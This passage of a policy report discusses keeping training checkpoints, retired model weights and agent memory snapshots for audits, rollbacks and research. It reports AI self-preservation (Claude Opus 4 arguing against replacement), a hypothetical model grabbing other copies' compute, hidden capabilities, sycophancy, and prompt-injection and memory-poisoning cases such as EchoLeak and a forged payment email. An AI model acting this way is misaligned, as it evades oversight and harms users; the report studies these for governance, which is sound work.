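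Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is another gap because the developer can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist when training starts. Cursor's Composer model, which learns from the reactions of live users, has this problem. Choi and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for data that arrives in large batches: computing a new seed for each batch. They consider the general case unsolved.

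### How close the methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart rated verification methods by feasibility and estimated how long each would take to develop. They rated registries of training transcripts "high", with a development time of less than a year. They rated partial re-running "medium", with one to five years. A family of secure hardware that could log a chip's memory, among other functions, also got "medium", with two to five years. The main obstacle to re-running is the need for a cluster that both sides trust with the code and weights, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. They had hostile states in mind, so a domestic regulator that can fine the company it inspects might need less time. They also note that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which needs little new technology but exposes more secrets.

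Brundage and colleagues expect training verification to become possible later than ordinary audits. They define four levels of assurance and place "proof of training" records at the third, where auditors have full access and monitor the company for years. The fourth level adds hardware checks and is meant to withstand deliberate deception. In January 2026, they thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an audit at the third or fourth level would cost several million dollars a year.

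Companies can thus keep transcripts well before outsiders can check them, which gives legislators some reason to require retention early. A regulator might be able to examine a run from 2026 with methods that become available in 2029, but only if the company kept the checkpoints and recorded hashes of the data and settings at the time. Shavit suggests companies could start by voluntarily publishing hashed transcripts. This would stop a company from later changing its record of the runs it had disclosed, without revealing the data. It would not prove that the company had no other runs. An early requirement would also make companies pay for storage from the first day, when nobody knows whether the future methods will work against a determined forger.

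### Checkpoints as a tool for auditors

Auditors can use checkpoints without proving anything about the training data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to query several checkpoints or variants of a model even at the lowest of their four levels. Such an audit is already possible, takes from a few weeks to a few months, and would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor doesn't need the weights or a trusted cluster. The company would have to keep the checkpoints only until the audit ended, although they might be needed again if an accident happened two years later.

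An auditor could find when a habit appeared without testing every checkpoint. With 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor could test the middle one for the habit, then keep halving the range. This would locate the change in about ten tests, provided the habit persisted once it appeared.

Public checkpoints suggest that this assumption is not always safe. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, has published checkpoints from its Pythia models and the exact order of their training data. Choi and colleagues found that in these models, as in GPT-2, memory of a passage peaked just after the model trained on it. The peak was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. In GPT-2, they also saw the memory fade gradually as training went on. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model had ever memorised someone's medical records might therefore find little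 trace of them in the final weights but a clear one in a checkpoint from the middle of training. The halving method could also miss it, so the auditor would have to test every checkpoint in the series.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. In the GPT-2 experiment, almost 500 million tokens of text lay between checkpoints. An auditor could ask the developer to re-run the interval and save more often, which Choi and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce the computation needed for verification. But the developer can do this properly only if it kept the optimizer's values as well as the weights. The re-run would also differ slightly from the original, so a behavior that arose from a small chance event in training might not appear the second time.

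## Keep released models so that they can be used again

Intermediate checkpoints mainly interest people who investigate how a model was developed. Two other groups want companies to keep the released versions of finished models runnable. One group wants a fallback in case a new version turns out to be faulty or dangerous. The other wants old models preserved for research, for users who have grown attached to them, and possibly for the models' own sake. It would be hard to write one rule for both groups, because a fallback has to be running within hours but may only need to be a version or two old, while a historian might want a model from ten years ago and could wait a month for it.

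### A fallback for when a new version fails

Testing before release misses some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a model do more. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore urges developers to plan how they will restrict a model after release. The options range from blocking individual users or limiting the number of requests to shutting the model down. Such a plan works only for models that people reach through the developer's servers, because a developer can't take back weights it has published.

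In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company moves most users back to the previous generation until it has closed the loophole or removed the dangerous capability. A few approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, keep the new model because an interruption could lead to deaths.

Sometimes a company has to withdraw the model from those customers too. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a plan for this, such as switching to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should also allow the developer to restrict the model, and exempt emergencies from any uptime promises so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model early. Customers would need such a plan even if models never failed, because a government can also take one away. *Anthropic's open-weights silence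 after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A contract doesn't guarantee a working backup, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that some customers may prepare badly or not at all. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

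They also warn that the earlier model may have the same fault. In another of their invented cases, a user asks a week-old model to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, one copy of the model hijacks requests that users sent to other copies and replaces them with parts of its own task. The night staff shut the model down. The company then decides to test whether earlier models would do the same before bringing any of them back.

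Whether a rollback helps therefore depends on where the fault came from. If it entered with the latest change, the previous version won't have it. If it comes from data or methods the company has used for years, several generations may share it, and there may be no safe version to return to. An older model can also be safer simply because it is less capable. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a stronger one, and the industry then discusses moving other products back to weaker versions.

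Some safety policies now include such a plan. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not make a released model safe enough by other means, it would replace the model with one below the relevant danger threshold. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its risks are unacceptable, but withdrawing a model does not settle what users get instead.

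Programmers who pay for direct access to a model often have a fallback already. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 16 models in active service in late 2026, the oldest from October 2025. If a customer's software works poorly with Claude Fable 5.2, the customer can request Fable 5.1 instead, which the company expects to keep running until at least September 2027. Users of a chat product cannot switch back themselves if the company replaces the model but keeps the same name.

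### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had to do this kind of rollback in ChatGPT. It introduced GPT-4o there in May 2024 and released five major updates under the same name over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, in which software scores the model's answers by several measures and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes to improve the use of memory and include fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had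 been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its standard tests did not reveal the problem. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the good results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

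OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the fault and one more to undo it. Conditions for a rollback were close to ideal, because the previous version had been in service until that week, so its code and settings were current, and customers had had no time to build anything on the new one. Returning to a model from the year before would probably have taken much longer. The old version may also have had a milder form of the fault, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

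Afterwards the company said it would block a release over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These measures are meant to prevent or explain a bad release, and none concerns how OpenAI keeps old versions or how fast it can restore them. The company had kept the version it needed without any legal duty to do so.

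### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

A researcher who studies sycophancy might want the faulty version of GPT-4o more than its replacement, but a company that keeps models only for rollbacks would have no reason to keep that version. The case for preserving models is therefore broader than the need for a fallback, and in November 2025 Anthropic became the first large developer to accept much of that broader case.

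Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise also covers models that the company uses significantly for its own work from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences the model expresses about future models, and keep the transcripts with a report.

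Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping released models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers still have things to learn from old models. In tests, some models have taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests that retirement affects.

The promise has several gaps:

- It covers weights but does not mention the system prompts, filters, settings or serving code that made up each released version.
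- It does not oblige Anthropic to run an old model again or let outsiders study it.
- It leaves "significant" internal use undefined, so the company decides which unreleased models qualify.
- It provides no outside check that the files exist and are intact.
- It commits the company to recording models' preferences, but not to acting on them.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also depends on the company surviving, as Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes and to hold them until publishing them would be safe. Without such an arrangement, whoever ran or bought the failed company would control the weights and might see little value in paying to store them. A legal duty could be more reliable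 than a company's promise, because a legislature can also bind the company's successor.

Some people would like Anthropic to publish its old weights instead. Anyone could then keep copies, so preserving the models would no longer depend on the company's survival. Mowshowitz thinks this request is unreasonable because the weights would reveal trade secrets, and also doubts that publishing them would be good for the models.

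Anthropic retired eight models from its own platforms between the promise and the end of November 2026, and one of them is still available. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired this model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat product, and to programmers on request. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting. In its retirement interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. The company has not committed to doing the same for every later model, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number.

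### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Paying customers who were attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. TIME reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

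On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some users needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since tried to give newer models the same qualities, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could use the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April, while programmers kept their access.

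A share of 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every hundred million users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, thought that most healthy people would cope with losing a favourite chatbot but that some users of GPT-4o might grieve.

Storing the weights does not help these users unless the company also runs the model, and a duty to keep running it would be hard to defend in this case. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Häggström calls the attachment to GPT-4o misguided, because a servile and flattering model may reinforce its users' prejudices. The qualities that some users miss may be among the reasons for retiring a model. A duty only to store the weights would avoid this conflict and preserve the evidence in case users later claimed that the model had harmed them.

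As of November 2025, Mowshowitz had not seen any other AI lab make a promise like Anthropic's. OpenAI has mostly offered users time to adapt. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets these customers use some older models for a limited period. TIME reported that Altman said the company might one day share a copy of GPT-4 as a "museum artifact". This suggests that OpenAI still has the weights, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

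### Research, and the possible interests of models

Almost nobody in this debate disputes the research argument. Häggström gives the example of measuring progress. If someone publishes a better test in 2028, researchers can trace the trend since 2024 only if they can run the test on models from each year. But if a company keeps the weights private, only its own researchers can use them. Outside researchers would need access, such as the access Anthropic offers to Opus 3 on request.

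The possible interests of models are far more controversial. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made an early case for taking them into account in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They argued that developers should store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, in case people in the future conclude that these systems mattered morally and want to improve their existence. Ideally this would include the full state of each running copy when it stopped. They thought about 0.1% of the cost of running a system might be a reasonable amount to spend on this.

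Keeping the weights may not benefit a model. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* distinguishes several things that might have interests. One is the model itself, but if a model is an abstract object, like a number, deleting a file cannot destroy it. Another is a single conversation as it runs on particular machines, which the weights do not record. Storing the weights would help mainly if what matters is the chance for the same character to exist again. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to store each copy's full state covers more of these possibilities but requires keeping much more than the released model.

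Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, make a related objection. They argue that a model's existence consists partly of its ongoing relationships and uses, which end when the company stops running it and don't simply resume if it returns years later. They also point out that a company that can revive a model may never do so. They would prefer that companies retire models only when demand has fallen very low, or hand them to an independent foundation to keep them running.

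Models' statements about retirement are weak evidence of what they prefer. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. Outsiders who had talked with it at length replied that it was far more expressive with them and sometimes seemed distressed. Mowshowitz doubts that either setting reveals the model's real preferences, since a model adapts its style to the situation, and Anthropic itself warns that the setting can bias the answers. In an unfinished essay, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are more averse to retirement than newer ones, and suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. But Anthropic has said that it deals with such behaviour partly by training models to view retirement more positively, so the newer models may seem less averse only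 because the training changed their answers.

The safety argument applies whether or not models have feelings. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if they know the company will keep their weights. Mowshowitz adds that future models will learn from the public record how companies treated earlier ones.

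Häggström rejects this reasoning. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise become dangerous, they should never have released that AI. This is persuasive as a standard for releasing models, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do with models it has already released. Researchers could test the disputed effect by running the same scenarios with and without a credible promise of storage.

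The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds talk of model welfare absurd but fully supports archiving weights. A legislator could likewise support preservation for research alone.

Häggström accepts that the four reasons make a considerable case, but he argues that Anthropic should not have made the promise. Suppose a model has been in use for months when someone discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Häggström finds this plausible, since a capable model might hide its abilities from testers. Anthropic would have to shut the model down at once. If the company also kept the weights, as promised, someone could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. He thinks that if the danger were severe enough, the company should break its promise and delete them.

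His argument doesn't weaken the case for a fallback, because a company that withdraws a dangerous model needs the version before it. But deleting the dangerous model would make it harder for investigators to find out why the tests had missed the danger. One of Häggström's readers suggested a compromise: keep the weights on machines with no network connection, let safety researchers study them for a fixed period, and then delete them.

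### Does a kept version still work?

A well-kept file of weights stays the same for decades, but the software and machines used to run it change every few months. When a company retires a model, it moves the chips to newer models and has little reason to keep updating the old serving code. According to Mowshowitz, the two main costs of offering old models are keeping them compatible with current systems and having machines ready to answer requests.

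Tessera and Janus think this work takes less effort than companies suggest. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, customers can pay in advance for dedicated capacity. According to Tessera and Janus, Amazon can then start the model from an image, a fixed copy of the complete working software, with little effort from Anthropic. A retention rule could require companies to store such an image with the weights.

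The image would still need chips that can run it. Once data centres have replaced those chips, engineers would have to adapt the software to new ones, which can change the model's answers. Anthropic's trouble with its three hardware platforms in 2025 shows how hard such changes can be to notice. To detect them, the company could store a few thousand questions with the old model's answers and the settings that produced them. Engineers could then put the same questions to the restored model and look for differences larger than chance would explain.

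Old software also has known security holes. If a company restores an image from two years ago, attackers may have had two years to study flaws in the programs it contains. Engineers can replace those programs, but they have to check that the model behaves as before. Security holes matter much less to an investigator, who can run the old image unchanged on machines cut off from the internet.

The model's safeguards also become outdated. People keep inventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and a retired model has had no updates to resist the recent ones. Tessera and Janus doubt that this matters much. They argue that attackers can already download capable models with no safeguards, and that the most harmful uses require abilities that only the newest models have. This argument is convincing for a model that is several years old, but less so for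 a fallback, which is usually only slightly less capable than the model it replaces. A company could put its current filters in front of the older model, but nobody would have tested that combination.

Customers' own software also makes it harder to return to an older model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of an older model that can take in less text at once and so rejects the long prompts customers wrote for its successor. Instructions tuned to one model may also work badly on another, and agents may have memories that the newer model wrote.

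The interface through which programs send requests changes too. For years, programmers could set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. Anthropic removed this setting for every model in the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now produce an error. If the company brought back a model from 2024 through that interface, a research program that relied on a low temperature for consistent answers would have to be changed before it could run.

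O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many customers depend on it. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built on them.

### Rehearsing the return

Many of these problems appear only when somebody tries to run the old version. A company that has stored a fallback but never tried it can't know whether it will work in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write down who may order each kind of restriction, and to train staff on the events that are most likely or would do the most harm. In their example of the hijacked requests, the night team can act while the chief executive is asleep because the plan authorizes it to.

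Besides training staff, a provider could rehearse switching back to the previous version. Every three months, for instance, it could send a small share of ordinary requests to that version, measure how long the switch took and record what broke. Customers with safety-critical systems could run them on the previous version for an hour at an agreed time. Anthropic already advises customers to test their software on a new model well before the old one retires, and they could run the same tests on the previous version.

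A law meant to secure a fallback could therefore require providers to keep the previous version in working order for perhaps a year after replacing it, and to show through regular trials that they can restore it within a set time. For older models kept for research, it could require providers only to keep the weights, the image and the sample answers, not to be able to restore the models quickly. Trials can establish that the old version runs and works with customers' software, but they would not reveal every weakness, and the old version may share an undiscovered fault with its replacement.

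## Keep the memory and state of AI agents

An agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same, so a provider that can restore an old model may still be unable to restore an earlier state of an agent. For example, an agent that has worked in a company's purchasing department for six months may have saved hundreds of notes about which suppliers deliver late, who must approve large orders and what errors invoices usually contain. Its next action depends on those notes as well as on the model's weights, so loading the same weights with an empty memory would lose what the agent learned in those six months.

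Investigators and operators could both use a saved copy of the agent's state, but few developers offer a way to restore one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry state between sessions and found only 27 that offered any rollback.

### What a usable snapshot holds

A snapshot is a copy of an agent's state at one moment, complete enough to run the agent again from there. For the purchasing agent, it would need at least these parts:

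| Part | Example | What can happen if it is missing or from another date |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files or database | Suppliers' bank details, lessons from past orders | The agent acts on different facts |
| Conversation history | An instruction to hold a payment until Friday | The agent pays on Wednesday |
| Open tasks | Invoices that await approval | The agent drops a job or does it twice |
| Tool versions | The release of the accounting software | A command fails or has a different effect |
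| Permissions | Accounts the agent can use, spending limits | The agent loses access, or regains access that someone has revoked |
| Exact model version | The model, its system prompt and settings | The same memory leads to different actions |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds information about the memory's format and any steps needed to convert it. If an update changes how the software stores memories, the software may be unable to read an older snapshot.

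An investigator wants to know what permissions the agent had on the day of the incident, but an operator who restores the agent should not simply restore those permissions too. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, give the example of an agent that sends confidential documents to a saved list of employees. If an employee leaves and the operator then restores a snapshot from before she left, the agent may send her the next document. The operator therefore has to check the restored permissions and lists against the current ones.

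### Why the parts must come from the same moment

In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the cleaning but keeps the agent's record of the scan. Because that record is genuine, the agent may treat the project as safe and release the infected code.

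The same problem arises with running programs, which hold the contents of files in their working memory. If an operator restores only the files, a program may carry on with contents that no longer exist on disk. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore save a sandbox's files and memory together, between the agent's actions. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without affecting other systems.

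DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the coding tasks tested, one step changed on average 12.2% of the working memory and about 0.005% of the files. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds from a copy in live memory, or 9.29 from a copy on disk. A self-hosted version of E2B, a commercial sandbox system, took about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 to restore. Managing state took 39–51% of the total time with the older methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox. A company would therefore have little basis for objecting that frequent snapshots would slow its agents down, at least where each agent works inside one sandbox.

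### What agent products save

Many agent products already save snapshots so that work can resume after a crash or a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe the functions of five of them:

| Product | What it saves | When it saves | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, a toolkit for agent workflows | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer turns saving on | None |
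| CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | Usually after each task | None, but developers can set one |
| Hermes, a general-purpose agent | Files in the project folder | Before it changes files, if the user turns saving on | 20 snapshots per project and 500 MB in total |
| Cline, a coding agent | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and commands | None |
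| E2B | All files and running programs in the sandbox | When the developer's program requests it | None |

Anthropic's agent memory keeps the earlier versions of each memory file, which gives a detailed history of one part of the state. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB. Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both. This is convenient, but restoring only one can produce the kind of mismatch in the malware example.

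Wu and colleagues tested how well the five products restore an agent by running 347 tasks on each, or 1,735 runs in all, and restoring one randomly chosen snapshot from every run. In 67.2% of the runs, the snapshot left out something that mattered to the task, and the agent resumed with a different version of it. In 28%, all of them in Hermes or Cline, the restored parts came from different moments. E2B had neither problem in any run, because it copies the whole sandbox at once. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because the products save at different times. But the results suggest that a law requiring companies to "keep agent snapshots" would achieve little unless it also specified what a snapshot must contain.

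### A false memory found on day 20

Suppose that on day 3 the purchasing agent reads a forged email saying that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent saves the account number. On day 10 it condenses its notes into two summaries and copies the number into both. On day 20 the supplier complains that it hasn't received its money, and the company discovers the forgery.

The company could restore the snapshot from day 2. This removes the false number and every copy of it, but also everything the agent has properly learned since. The agent loses its record of the invoices it has paid since then, so it may pay them again. The company also has to know when the first forgery arrived, because the day 2 snapshot would still contain one that reached the agent on day 1.

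Deleting only the entry from day 3 would preserve nearly all of the agent's knowledge, but the number would remain in the two summaries, and the next payment might still go to the thief. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores that several agents share. Deletion can also destroy evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating a bad memory and recording what came from it before deleting it.

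The third option is to load the day 2 snapshot and replay everything the agent received from day 3 onwards, except the forged email. This would recover most of the genuine learning without the false number. But the company must have kept all those inputs, pay for 18 days of the agent's work again, and stop the agent from sending real payments and emails during the replay. The new history would also differ, because a model does not always respond the same way to the same inputs. Some of the inputs would no longer fit, such as the supplier's complaint, which makes no sense if the agent paid the right account.

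### Experiments on repairing memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to repair an agent after a memory error. The researchers built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which at least one faulty memory had changed the agent's answer. Some faulty memories were malicious, and others were out of date, belonged to another user or came from an inaccurate summary. The researchers identified the faulty memories in advance, so the experiment tested repair, not detection. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer without any of the false facts. They also repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory to see whether the error came back.

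| Repair | Cases recovered | Recovered cases in which the error returned | Good memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace the error and replay only the affected steps that matter to the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
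| Trace the error and replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Tracing relies on a record of which memories led to which claims, plans and actions. The software deletes the faulty memories, discards conclusions that have no other support, and works out the answer again. It recovered the most cases when it replayed only the affected steps, but the error later returned in over a quarter of those cases. Replaying nearly everything made the repair last longer but took about four times as many model calls.

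These repairs only roughly match the purchasing company's options. Wiping the memory removes more than restoring day 2 would, because it leaves no memories, and it probably failed so often because the agent needed some of the good ones to answer. The cases also provide little evidence about false information that has spread into summaries. The tracing software found 143 memories that might have come from faulty ones, but it classified 141 as independently supported and isolated none of them. Wang and colleagues ran each method only once. In a second test, on 50 cases, most of which contained several false memories, tracing recovered 68% and wiping the memory 6%.

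*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with the summaries more directly. Its software first withdraws everything that came from a bad source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material. Without this repair, the agents' exposure to invalid memories ranged from 69.8% to 94.3%, depending on the system and the test. The repair reduced it to zero, provided the software had a complete record of where each item came from. *MemTX* (2026), a similar design, also needs a complete record. If the agent copied the bank account number into a summary without recording the source, the software will not find the copy.

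Malicious instructions are even harder to remove when they are embedded in otherwise genuine memories. Tests of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for agents' memory operations, compared seven procedures for recovering from 30 planted malicious entries. The best one deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both doing nothing and wiping the memory score 0. No automatic procedure short of a wipe could remove the embedded instructions. If the purchasing agent had saved the false account number in the same note as a real delivery date, a person would have to edit the note.

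An operator with only old snapshots would therefore have to either lose weeks of work or risk keeping the error. A retention duty would be more useful if it also covered the source of each memory and the later entries based on it.

### Restoring an agent does not undo what it did

None of these repairs recovers the money that the purchasing agent sent to the thief. Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Suppose a manager approves an invoice, the system saves a snapshot, and the agent pays but crashes before recording the payment. After the restore, the invoice appears approved but unpaid, so the agent pays again. If the agent instead records the payment before making it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened.

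Wu and colleagues tested agents that acted before recording the action and agents that recorded it first, in 96 workflows that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps. The restored agent repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when it acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. They deliberately interrupted at the worst moment, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In the 1,735 runs, only 2.3% lost track of an outside effect, but few of those tasks involved outside services. One remedy is for the agent to give each payment a unique number, so the payment service can recognise a repeated request and refuse to charge twice.

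*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses "rollback" to mean undoing an agent's actions. It proposes shared systems through which users could ask banks, online platforms and other services to do this. A bank could cancel a mistaken transfer, and a message service could remove a text that hijacks one agent after another. Two users could also agree in advance to reverse a trade if an independent monitor found that one user's agent had manipulated the other's.

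Businesses may resist this, since a shop cannot plan its stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments could then step in, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Easy reversal might also make developers and users careless. To counter this, the proposal would treat reversal like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of the cost. Such a system still could not reverse physical injuries.

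*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines the two meanings of rollback. Its rollback restores an earlier state and takes any available compensating action, such as a refund, for each outside effect since then. The operator needs a list of those effects, which a snapshot taken before they happened cannot contain.

### Logs and snapshots

That list would come from a log, which records events in order. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for organisations to keep tamper-evident logs of what changed in an AI system, when, and who authorised it. In the paper's example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to work out which model, prompt and settings were in use that day. A good log would contain those details. But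 as with the rejected job applicant, the bank would need a snapshot as well as a log to find out whether a different customer would have got the same advice.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need for both purposes. They want developers and deployers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. They also want investigators to be able to learn how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model and the system, the settings, and access to the system itself.

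Ezell and colleagues apply their list to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. Public reports describe the attack but do not explain why Copilot obeyed. Its logs could show how it processed the email, and a change log could show what Microsoft repaired. Testing other wordings of the email would require the version of Copilot from before the repair.

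Even with a perfect snapshot, a rerun may not repeat the original events. In half of Wu and colleagues' runs with E2B, work repeated from the same snapshot differed in a way that could affect the task. An investigator would therefore have to run the agent many times and report how often it made the same mistake.

A log that contains the full text of every change to an agent's memory can replace some snapshots, because someone can use it to rebuild the memory as it stood on any date. Entries such as "memory updated at 14:02" don't contain enough information for this. Legislators could therefore require companies to log the content of each change and let them decide how often to save a full copy.

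It is less clear how long companies should keep these records. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period for activity logs, which companies would extend after an incident or for risky uses such as financial decisions. They mention that Anthropic, at the time, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that rule, the forged email from day 3 would still exist if the company discovered the fraud on day 20, but would be gone by day 40. The EU's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would cover both dates, but these logs often contain personal data, which is a reason to delete them sooner.

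### Who should keep the state

Governments began to issue guidance on AI agents in 2026 but have mostly left open whether to keep their memory and state. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint advice from six agencies in five countries. The agencies urge developers and vendors to build in a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours". They want vendors and operators to keep comprehensive logs and monitor agents' use of memory. They also recommend running some agents where they cannot write to the logs, and having a person approve any request to delete logs. This would help preserve evidence if an attacker took control of an agent. But the agencies do not call for snapshots of memory or set a period for keeping them.

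Singapore launched IMDA's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, organisations should consider the risk of malicious entries in memory and divide responsibilities clearly among their teams. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, and that the framework covers third-party agents. This is an argument for placing the retention duty on the deployer, who would have to answer for the harm.

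The deployer doesn't always control the state, though. If the purchasing company uses a memory service that the model's provider hosts, the provider has the files. If the company builds its own agent with LangGraph, the memory may be in the company's database, where the provider cannot preserve it. A programmer who runs Cline on a laptop may have the only copy of its snapshots. Ezell and colleagues note that users may also be the only people who know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and suggest that developers ask them to volunteer these details.

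The services an agent uses also hold evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a deployer's logs may show how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's effects. In the forged-email case, the company's records would show why the agent changed the account number, and the bank's would show where the money went. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers so that investigators can match records from different organisations.

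Providers of agent software could reasonably be required to build in ways to save, export and restore the state, and businesses that control the stored state could be required to keep it. The AI Act divides responsibility for logs in much the same way. Private users could be exempt, since fining a student for clearing a coding assistant's history would be excessive.

The duty would also have to bind the model's provider, as with the bank's assistant that runs on a rented model. If the bank must keep an agent's memory for two years, the provider should not be allowed to delete the model after one year.

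## Delete what is no longer needed: the case against retention

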